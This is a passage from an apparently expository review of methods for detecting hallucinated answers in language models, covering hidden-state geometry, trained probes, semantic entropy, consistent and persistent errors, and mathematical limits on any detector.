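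Combining the measures was more informative. When attention was broad, the error rate was 5.0% if the hidden states matched the facts well and 22.2% if they matched poorly. When attention was concentrated and the match was poor, the error rate was 10.9%. Broad attention to the source therefore went with both the lowest and the highest error rates, so it is a poor measure of support by itself.

### Shifts between layers

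Other detectors look for a characteristic geometry in the hidden states without comparing them with a source. *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) measures how a token's representation changes between layers a fixed distance apart. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The method averages these shifts over the answer and adds features of the word probabilities, such as the lowest probability of the top token at any step. A small neural network trained on labelled answers converts these features into a score.

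On the HaluEval benchmark, Dasgupta and colleagues compared HalluShift with an earlier classifier that uses only word probabilities. HalluShift was much more accurate on dialogue (88% against 66%), slightly less accurate on questions (92% against 95%) and about equal on summaries (99% against 98%). HalluShift also uses word probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the shifts contribute. In addition, ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, and they may be easier to recognise than errors a model makes on its own.

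### What geometric measures respond to

If a geometric measure separates good answers from bad ones, it may be responding to something other than falsehood. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this by changing one property of an answer at a time. They wrote answers to questions in multiplication, the dates of historical events and counting words, all with numerical answers. An example is "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then made the number wrong, answered a different question, cut the answer short or repeated it with contradictory numbers. Llama 3.1 8B read the finished texts, and the researchers calculated three statistics from its internal states:

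- The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' hidden states span. It is larger when they point in many different directions.
- Matrix entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over those directions.
- The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

| Flaw in the answer | Hidden score (AUROC) | Matrix entropy (AUROC) | Attention score (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
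| Large numerical error, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Large numerical error, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Large numerical error, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Large numerical error, all subjects together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer cut short, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Repeated with contradictory numbers, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

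The hidden score and the attention score detected irrelevant or incomplete answers far better than wrong ones. Contradictory repetition also scored as less suspicious than a correct answer on both measures. A detector built on these scores could therefore do well on a benchmark whose bad answers are often off-topic and still miss a plausible wrong date. The figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer that gave the best result.

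Mixing the subjects made errors harder to detect because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies in which the number was 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower. This raised the AUROC for small errors across all subjects to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

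The improvement is impressive, but when the error is small enough, one of the altered copies contains the right number, and the test may work because the model favours that copy. A model that had learned a wrong date in training might favour that date over nearby ones in the same way. It is also much less obvious which alternatives to try for a name or an explanation than for a number.

### Off-topic answers and errors within the topic

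Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, found a similar divide without access to the model that wrote the answers. He used sentence encoders, separate programs that turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings are close together. His method compares the direction from each question to its answer with the average direction for answers known to be grounded. An answer that brings in an invented institution or a mechanism from another field should point in a different direction.

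The method worked moderately well on claims that experts had marked as inaccurate in the ExpertQA dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for a standard entailment classifier. But on TruthfulQA, where the true and false answers to a question share its topic and much of its vocabulary, it scored 0.535, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, for example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both Australian cities and fit the question equally well. Marín suggests that this happens because training rewards such encoders for placing related texts close together, whether or not the texts are true. This is a working hypothesis, and he has no formal proof of it.

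He also had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, then checked whether each false answer was less similar to its question than the correct one. Across four encoders, the false answer was less similar in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. In subjects where a wrong answer can have the same form as a right one, as when describing a programming command, the rate was only 57%. All the false answers came from one English speaker, so other people's might be easier or harder to detect.

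### Probes for correctness

The geometric measures use formulas that researchers chose in advance. A probe can instead learn from examples which features of a hidden state go with errors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that how well a probe detects errors depends on which token's hidden state it reads. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of the exact answer, such as "Dijon" in "The engineer was born in Dijon", and it detected errors better than existing methods did. They also found cases where the hidden states encoded the right answer although the model consistently gave a wrong one. Repeated sampling would not reveal such an error, but a probe might.

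However, a probe trained on one dataset often failed on another. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, which they take as evidence against a single, universal representation of truth. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that information about truth is mixed up with details of the subject. It proposes asking the model whether a statement is true before reading the model's hidden states, to make the relevant pattern more consistent across subjects.

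More complex probes can also be used, but their results are harder to interpret. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses small neural networks, arguing that linear probes miss more complicated patterns. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues for linear probes because they can find only what the hidden states already encode in a simple form, while a larger probe may compute the answer itself. The larger probe may detect fabrication better, but its success is weaker evidence of what the model's hidden states encode.

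### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended probes to long answers and larger models. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in tens of thousands of generated texts and label each one as supported or not. Their probe then reads the hidden state of every token as the model writes, and the score of a name or date is the highest score of any token in it. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, a small set of extra weights inside the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

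| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These are among the best results for any kind of signature, and the gains are largest on long answers, where word probabilities and sampling do badly. The probes also transferred better than Orgad and colleagues' findings would suggest. They worked on medical prompts and mathematics, although the training data contained no mathematics and none of the medical test prompts. When tested on trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower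 on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Varied training material seems to help a good deal, but these results don't show that the probes have found a general representation of truth.

The labels record whether a web search supported a detail. Details with too little evidence counted as hallucinated, so a true but poorly documented name could get the same label as an invented one. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

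The best probe for the 70-billion-parameter model caught about 72% of the unsupported details in long answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score rose too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers. The method is meant to detect invented details, so it may miss a false relationship between two real people.

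### Reading another model's answer

A probe can also work on text that a different model wrote. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when the probed model read another model's answers than when it read its own. *Grounding Probes* uses the same idea to check whether an answer is faithful to a supplied passage. An observer model reads the passage and the answer, and a linear probe classifies the average hidden state of the answer's tokens. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses another model's hidden states to locate the unsupported words within an answer.

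This lets outsiders check answers from commercial models, but the observer didn't write the answer, so its hidden states can't show whether the writer was guessing. A successful probe more likely detects that a name is unfamiliar to the observer or doesn't fit the context. Larger observers did better in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, which fits this explanation because larger models have usually learned more facts. Their probes also had more trainable weights, though, which may have helped.

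### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It may use the same association to say that he was born in Chicago, which is false. For an obscure person such as "Brenda Johnston", it may produce a plausible city instead.

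To separate these kinds of error, the researchers asked two small models 12,293 factual questions and repeated each calculation with attention to the person or thing in the question blocked. If this changed the answer's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed a wrong answer as associated. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They then tested several signals on each kind of error. For LLaMA 3 8B, the AUROCs were:

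| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia page views, which have nothing to do with the model's calculations, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of what a probe detects could therefore be the obscurity of the question's subject. Associated errors made up 16% of this model's wrong answers overall, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often.

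The method partly builds in this contrast, because it defines associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but they found the same resemblance when they altered the hidden states directly. The study covers only short factual completions by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger models. A probe score of 0.69 shows that the hidden states contain some information about associated errors that the answer's probability does not.

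The false claim that Obama was born in Chicago is a problem even for a test that checks only for support. Text that links Obama with Chicago doesn't support the claim, so a model that makes it is fabricating. But the model's answer draws on a real association, and its internal states look much like those behind a grounded answer.

There is still a good case for using internal states rather than the output alone. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on internal signals were better at detecting errors that no rephrasing corrected than methods based on expressed doubt or on agreement between samples. They tested only two models and a handful of methods, some of which combine several signals.

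This result is compatible with the one on recall. If a model guesses the same opening time in every sample, its hidden states might still show that it recalled little about that particular museum, and a probe could flag the answer. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, internal signals can reveal some consistent errors caused by missing knowledge, but will often miss those caused by a strong, misleading association.

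## Which false answers look grounded, and which true ones look fabricated?

A detector can work as intended and still pass a false answer or flag a true one. It passes false answers that the model gives as confidently as facts it has learned. The model may have learned something false in training, the fact may have changed since then, or the model may give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Detectors flag true answers mostly when the subject is obscure or the question has several good answers.

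### Learned falsehoods and outdated facts

A model can learn a widespread misconception as firmly as a fact, and a fact it has learned can go out of date. If a museum changed its opening time after the model's training ended, the model will probably give the old time in every sample, with high word probabilities and internal states typical of recall. This answer is false but grounded, like the one copied from the outdated leaflet, so a test for fabrication should pass it.

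Learned falsehoods may be common. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by cause, using repeated answers and a separate test of what the model had learned. They attributed 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, but only 5% to 9% of those on three other question sets. They warn against comparing these rough percentages strictly, because they gave each error a single cause after the fact and used different rules for each question set.

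### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) first reported this, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extended the work.

To find out what a model can answer, the researchers asked each question six times, once with the most likely token at every step and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt included three worked examples. If all six answers matched the reference answer exactly, they concluded that the model had learned that answer. Llama 3.1 8B passed this test on 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions, a set of search queries. It got all six answers wrong on 31% of the TriviaQA questions and 64% of those in Natural Questions, so few questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

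The researchers then put the answerable questions into different prompts. In the first study, one prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another told a story about two students, with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added everyday requests, invented personas and instructions to be truthful. The models now got 4% to 14% of the answerable questions wrong, depending on the model, question set and type of prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

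They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to answerable questions counted as certain in *HACK*, compared with 10% to 40% in the first study. For Mistral 7B, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions when measured by first-token probability, and 11% and 20% when measured by semantic entropy.

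These are not shares of all errors. Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of its answerable questions in Natural Questions after an everyday request. If 40% of those answers were high-certainty errors, such errors affected fewer than 4% of the answerable questions.

The percentages are also the miss rate of a detector with a well-chosen threshold. No detector separates right and wrong answers perfectly, so some confident errors were inevitable. Simhi and colleagues argue that these errors are more than noise because the same questions produce them under different prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors from two types of prompt overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. But a question that produces high certainty under one prompt probably does so under another, which would create some extra overlap.

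The researchers found better evidence that the models had learned the answers when they shifted a model's internal states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on answerable questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

Instruction training seems to make false answers look more grounded. About 20% of errors by the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of Gemma 2's errors was about the same with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

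### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 others sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

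The researchers also tested detectors on each kind of error separately. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Unstable errors | Consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average word probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions (TriviaQA) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
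| The SciQ probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did badly on consistent errors, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets. This follows almost by definition, because if 15 samples agree, another ten will probably agree too and give an entropy of zero. The definition of a consistent error doesn't force word probabilities or probes to fail, so their results are more informative.

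Tan and colleagues tested detectors only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they did not show that a given consistent error is harder to detect in a larger model. But a detector becomes less effective overall when consistent errors make up a larger share of the total, even if neither kind of error becomes harder to detect. Suppose a small model makes 400 unstable errors and 100 consistent ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. The AUROC over all errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds. Using the table's figures for semantic entropy, the overall AUROC is 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the larger one.

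Different models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a consistent error. The researchers therefore added a probe on a second model, which reads the first model's answer. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own internal states had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a larger model that has learned more facts. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses models of similar size and measures how much their answers disagree. Neither method is likely to catch a misconception that all the models learned from the same web pages.

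### Errors that rephrasing does not correct

An error that a model always makes with one wording may disappear with another. Kim and colleagues used this to sort the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, with several instructions and sampling settings. They then put each question that the model had originally got wrong into one of three groups:

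- **Correctable error:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer. Kim and colleagues call this a semantic illusion.
- **Persistent error:** every version gets a wrong answer, and the model never expresses doubt. This is their definition of confabulation.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but the model expresses doubt in at least one.

About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 at about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on answerable questions would generally count as correctable, because another prompt produces the right answer.

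However, a correct answer to one paraphrase doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact. A model that guesses independently, with a 5% chance of success each time, has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. For a typical correctable error, Llama was right on only about 13% of the paraphrases and Gemma on about 17%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues recognise that adding paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a correctable one but never the reverse, and they treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit.

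They labelled the questions under two schemes. One used only instructions that asked for an answer, while the other added an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The averages for the seven detectors based on uncertainty were:

| | Persistent errors | Correctable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
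| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Suspicion score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **"I don't know" allowed** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Suspicion score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Answers that expressed uncertainty had the highest suspicion scores and the lowest miss rates under both schemes. Kim and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to expressed uncertainty than to confident error, so a detector can score well on a benchmark by flagging answers that readers can already see are uncertain.

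The second half of the table supports this conclusion less well than the first. The labels describe how the model responded to all versions of a question, but the detectors were run only on the original version. A model may have given a confident wrong answer to the original question and expressed doubt only when an instruction allowed it. A detector would be right to flag that answer, even though the question is labeled as expressed uncertainty. Detectors also varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points for the miss rates.

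Persistent errors were also hard to correct. Correction methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the correctable errors they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that brought in outside information fixed about 20% of the persistent errors. Kim and colleagues suspect this rate is so low because the added information often doesn't include the missing fact.

### What remains when models say "I don't know"

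When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, but the same detectors missed 50% of the remaining ones, up from 34%. Most of the questions that left this group were ones on which the model could express doubt, and detectors tend to catch errors on those more easily. As developers train models to admit when they don't know something, the models should likewise make fewer errors, but the remaining ones should be harder to detect on average.

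In these data, the overall effect is small. Of 100 wrong answers, 98 counted as confident errors under the answer-only scheme, and the detectors missed about 34 (35%). With "I don't know" allowed, 68 counted as confident errors, and the detectors missed about 25 (37%). Correctable errors make up most of both groups, and their miss rate hardly changed. The effect could be larger in a model that makes few correctable errors.

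Leading models already decline many questions, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. It could also have declined the questions it got wrong, so those errors may resemble the ones that Kim and colleagues' detectors missed half the time, though the evidence comes from two much smaller models.

### Matching the detector to the cause

If errors have different causes, different detectors may suit them. Tong and colleagues distinguish four causes:

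| Cause | What happens | Suggested detectors | Share of TriviaQA errors | Share of GSM8K errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | The model has not learned the answer and guesses | Uncertainty measures, internal states | 37% | 21% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false answer | Comparison with outside evidence | 48% | 7% |
| Distraction | A misleading association outweighs the right answer | Keyword removal | 11% | 47% |
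| Unstable reasoning | Several lines of reasoning compete | Uncertainty measures, internal states | 2% | 20% |

Their example of distraction is a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Both recorded for the label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model answers Clapton, possibly because its training linked him more strongly with the label.

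To test whether training could have this effect, the researchers trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training text mentioned some of these facts more often for one person. The larger this difference, the more the models favoured the person who appeared more often with that fact. The effect was strong in one model and weak in another.

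Keyword removal looks for this kind of distraction in two stages. The program first calculates the margin between the two candidate answers:

margin = average log-probability of the chosen answer − average log-probability of the alternative

The program then neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how much the margin changes. Suppose the averages are −1.0 for Clapton and −1.4 for Stewart, a margin of 0.4. Neutralising "Warner Bros. Records" might change them to −1.6 and −1.2, so the margin becomes −0.4 and the model now scores Stewart higher. In the second stage, the program removes that keyword from the prompt and repeats the test on the others. "All-Stars" should now have a strong effect, because Stewart's higher score depends on it.

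A correct answer should show a different pattern. If the model had chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, removing that clue would leave no answer clearly more likely than the others, and no other keyword would matter much. A classifier trained on labelled answers learns to distinguish the two patterns.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of the best detector of each type were:

| Question set | Keyword removal | Internal states | Uncertainty measures | Outside evidence |
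| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScientistQA (choosing between two scientists) | 0.797 | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.987 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.604 |

The evidence-based detector scored almost perfectly on ScientistQA because it had access to full profiles of the scientists. Keyword removal scored 0.910 on the ScientistQA questions for which the model had learned the relevant facts. After training only on ScientistQA, it scored 0.931 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

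These results are strong, but they don't fit the proposed matching very well. Keyword removal scored highest on TriviaQA, where distraction accounts for only 11% of the errors, although it should do best where distraction is common. On GSM8K, distraction is the most common cause of errors, but detectors that use internal states or uncertainty did better than keyword removal. Tong and colleagues suggest that mistakes in mathematics are spread over many steps and don't depend on one keyword. Combining keyword removal with either of the other two types raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.821.

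The comparison also favours keyword removal in two ways. Unlike the uncertainty measures, keyword removal learns from labelled answers. It also needs a second candidate answer, and in ScientistQA one of the two candidates is always right. Someone checking an ordinary chatbot answer has no such pair, so a program would first have to generate a plausible alternative.

### True answers about obscure subjects

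A model can have low certainty in an answer it has learned. In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, many right answers had low certainty even though the model had answered the same question correctly six times out of six. Lowering the certainty threshold would prevent some of these false alarms, but more wrong answers would also count as certain.

Obscure names are especially likely to cause false alarms. Scores based on word frequency mark any rare name as suspicious. Detectors that use the model's probabilities or internal states may be similarly biased, since Cheang and colleagues found that a subject's popularity alone predicts some errors almost as well as a probe. A detector with this bias will tend to flag a correct birthplace for a little-known engineer and accept a wrong one for a famous politician.

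### Questions with several right answers

If a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs, then heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. If it gives each a third of the time, its semantic entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as if it were guessing equally among three possible birthdays. With N equally likely right answers, the entropy is ln N, so it rises with N.

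In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects detection. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too vague to answer without more information. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1.

Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as a program discards the most uncertain ones, up to 75% of the total. A value of 0 means the measure is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it discards wrong answers first every time. The averages over the five models for some of the measures were:

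| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density (sampling and word probabilities) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

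When questions had several right answers, true answers looked more like false ones, and all 16 measures were worse at telling them apart, though still of some use. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one right answer, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They answered one interpretation, with more apparent confidence than in their wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted every such answer as incorrect, which is strict because the model's interpretation may have been the one the user meant.

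*MAQA* (2024), the source of their original questions, had already shown that the AUROC of uncertainty measures falls when questions have several right answers. It fell more on MAQA's own questions about world knowledge than on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, most of which seem to ask for a single answer.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why uncertainty measures work better with one right answer. They compare the model's distribution over possible answers, p, with the true distribution, p\*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

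total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and KL(p\* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If there is only one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence, which is the model's error, equals −ln of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy in the model's distribution guarantees a large error. For example, if a model divides its probability equally among four answers, the right one gets 0.25 and the error is 1.39. Low entropy usually means a small error if the model is right most of the time.

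That guarantee no longer holds when there are several right answers. A model that gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each has almost no error if all three are correct, but an error of 1.10 if only one is. The model's distribution is identical in both cases, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them.

Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each answer appears with the subject in a large body of text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or about 67% and 33%. On questions like this, the uncertainty measures they tested performed close to chance.

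This result is much worse than that of Goloburda and colleagues, but they accept any right answer, while Tomov and colleagues expect a model to give each right answer about as often as it appears in text. A model that always answered "heat" would be right every time, yet its error would be infinite because it gives the other two answers no probability. The study by Goloburda and colleagues is therefore more relevant to someone who only wants a correct answer.

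### Open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks can have far more than three good answers. A model asked for an interesting fact about Paris might choose among 100 true statements with equal probability. Ten samples would usually contain nine or ten different facts, giving a semantic entropy between 2.16 and 2.30, about the same as ten blind guesses at a birthday.

Tomov and colleagues list summarisation, translation and writing code among the tasks that allow several valid outputs. Two accurate summaries of an article, for example, may mention different details. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering, so their figures don't show how many good summaries or translations a detector would flag.

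Asking a specific question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, removes much of this harmless variation. For example, "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" has one right answer, even if the original request could be answered correctly in hundreds of ways.

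## What can be proved about the limits of such tests?

Better engineering might fix some of a detector's mistakes, such as false alarms about rare names, but a short argument proves that others will remain however good the detector is. Researchers have also proved theorems about how often models must produce falsehoods and when a program can detect them, but several of these theorems cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

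### The same answer in a changed world

Suppose a model learned in training that Ana Ruiz is the mayor of a town. In one version of later events, she is still mayor, and in the other, she lost an election a week after training ended.

1. The training data are the same in both versions, so the trained model is the same.
2. Given the same prompt and the same random draws, the model produces the same answer, "Ana Ruiz".
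3. A tester calculates every signature from the model, the prompt and the output. The word probabilities, the repeated samples and the hidden states are therefore the same too.
4. A detector that uses only these signatures gives the same verdict in both versions.
5. The answer is true in one version and false in the other, so the verdict is wrong in one of them.

Adding randomness to the detector doesn't help. If it flags the answer 30% of the time, it raises a false alarm 30% of the time in the first version and misses the error 70% of the time in the second. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%.

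A signature can therefore track truth only to the extent that training did. Web search adds newer text to the prompt, but the same argument applies to changes more recent than the retrieved page.

Missing information about the user has a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The prompt and the answer would be the same if the user had meant mobile phones. The researchers leave such errors out of their theory.

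### When a correlation is enough

One reply is that a detector needs only a reliable correlation, not a guarantee. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this case, arguing that models tend to give plausible false answers when they are uncertain, so a threshold on uncertainty can flag many of these answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) also finds that models are generally uncertain when they make errors, except when they have learned a falsehood.

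The reply works if most errors come from causes that affect the signature, and if the mix of causes stays as it was when the tester chose the threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true, 160 are wrong guesses and 40 are outdated. A detector flags 80% of the wrong guesses and 10% of everything else. It therefore catches 132 of the 200 false answers, or 66%.

A year later, another 100 of the true answers have gone out of date. If the detector flagged these at the same rate as the other true answers, it had flagged 10 of them. It still flags the same 212 answers, but these now include only 142 of the 300 false ones, or 47%. The drop can't be detected from the scores. This problem rarely affects answers about multiplication or the dates of old battles, but it does affect answers about office holders, prices and opening times.

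### A limit on every test

How well any test can distinguish two groups of answers depends on how much the groups differ. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

"The test flags this answer" is one such event. Its probability among bad answers is the true positive rate, and its probability among good answers is the false positive rate. The gap between these rates can't be larger than the largest gap for any event, so

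true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose a suspicion score has only three levels:

| | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **True answers** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **False answers** | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Flagging only high scores catches 30% of the false answers but also flags 10% of the true ones. Flagging medium scores as well raises those rates to 60% and 40%. In both tests the rates differ by 20 percentage points, which is the limit. A test that caught 90% of the false answers would therefore have to flag at least 70% of the true ones.

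There is a matching limit for the AUROC. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives it in a survey of methods for recognising machine-written text, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions. With TV for the total variation distance, it is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.2 limits the AUROC to 0.68, and a distance of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55.

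These limits hold for every detector that works from the same observations, even one with unlimited computing power. A tester can raise the limit only by observing more than the text, such as the model's hidden states. If the signatures of outdated answers have the same distribution as those of current answers, the distance between the two distributions is zero and no test of those signatures can do better than guessing.

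### Why some theorems promise near-certainty

The limit can be much higher for long texts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

For example, suppose 20% of the tokens in true answers have high entropy, compared with 30% of those in false answers. The distance for one token is 0.1. For 100 independent tokens, the best test flags answers with at least 25 high-entropy tokens. It flags about 89% of the false answers and 13% of the true ones, so the distance is about 0.76. For 1,000 tokens, the distance is above 0.999.

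Both conditions are necessary. If the tokens in an answer either all had high entropy or all had low entropy, the tester would learn no more from 1,000 tokens than from one, and the distance would stay at 0.1. If the shares were 20% in both groups, the distance would be zero for any number of independent tokens.

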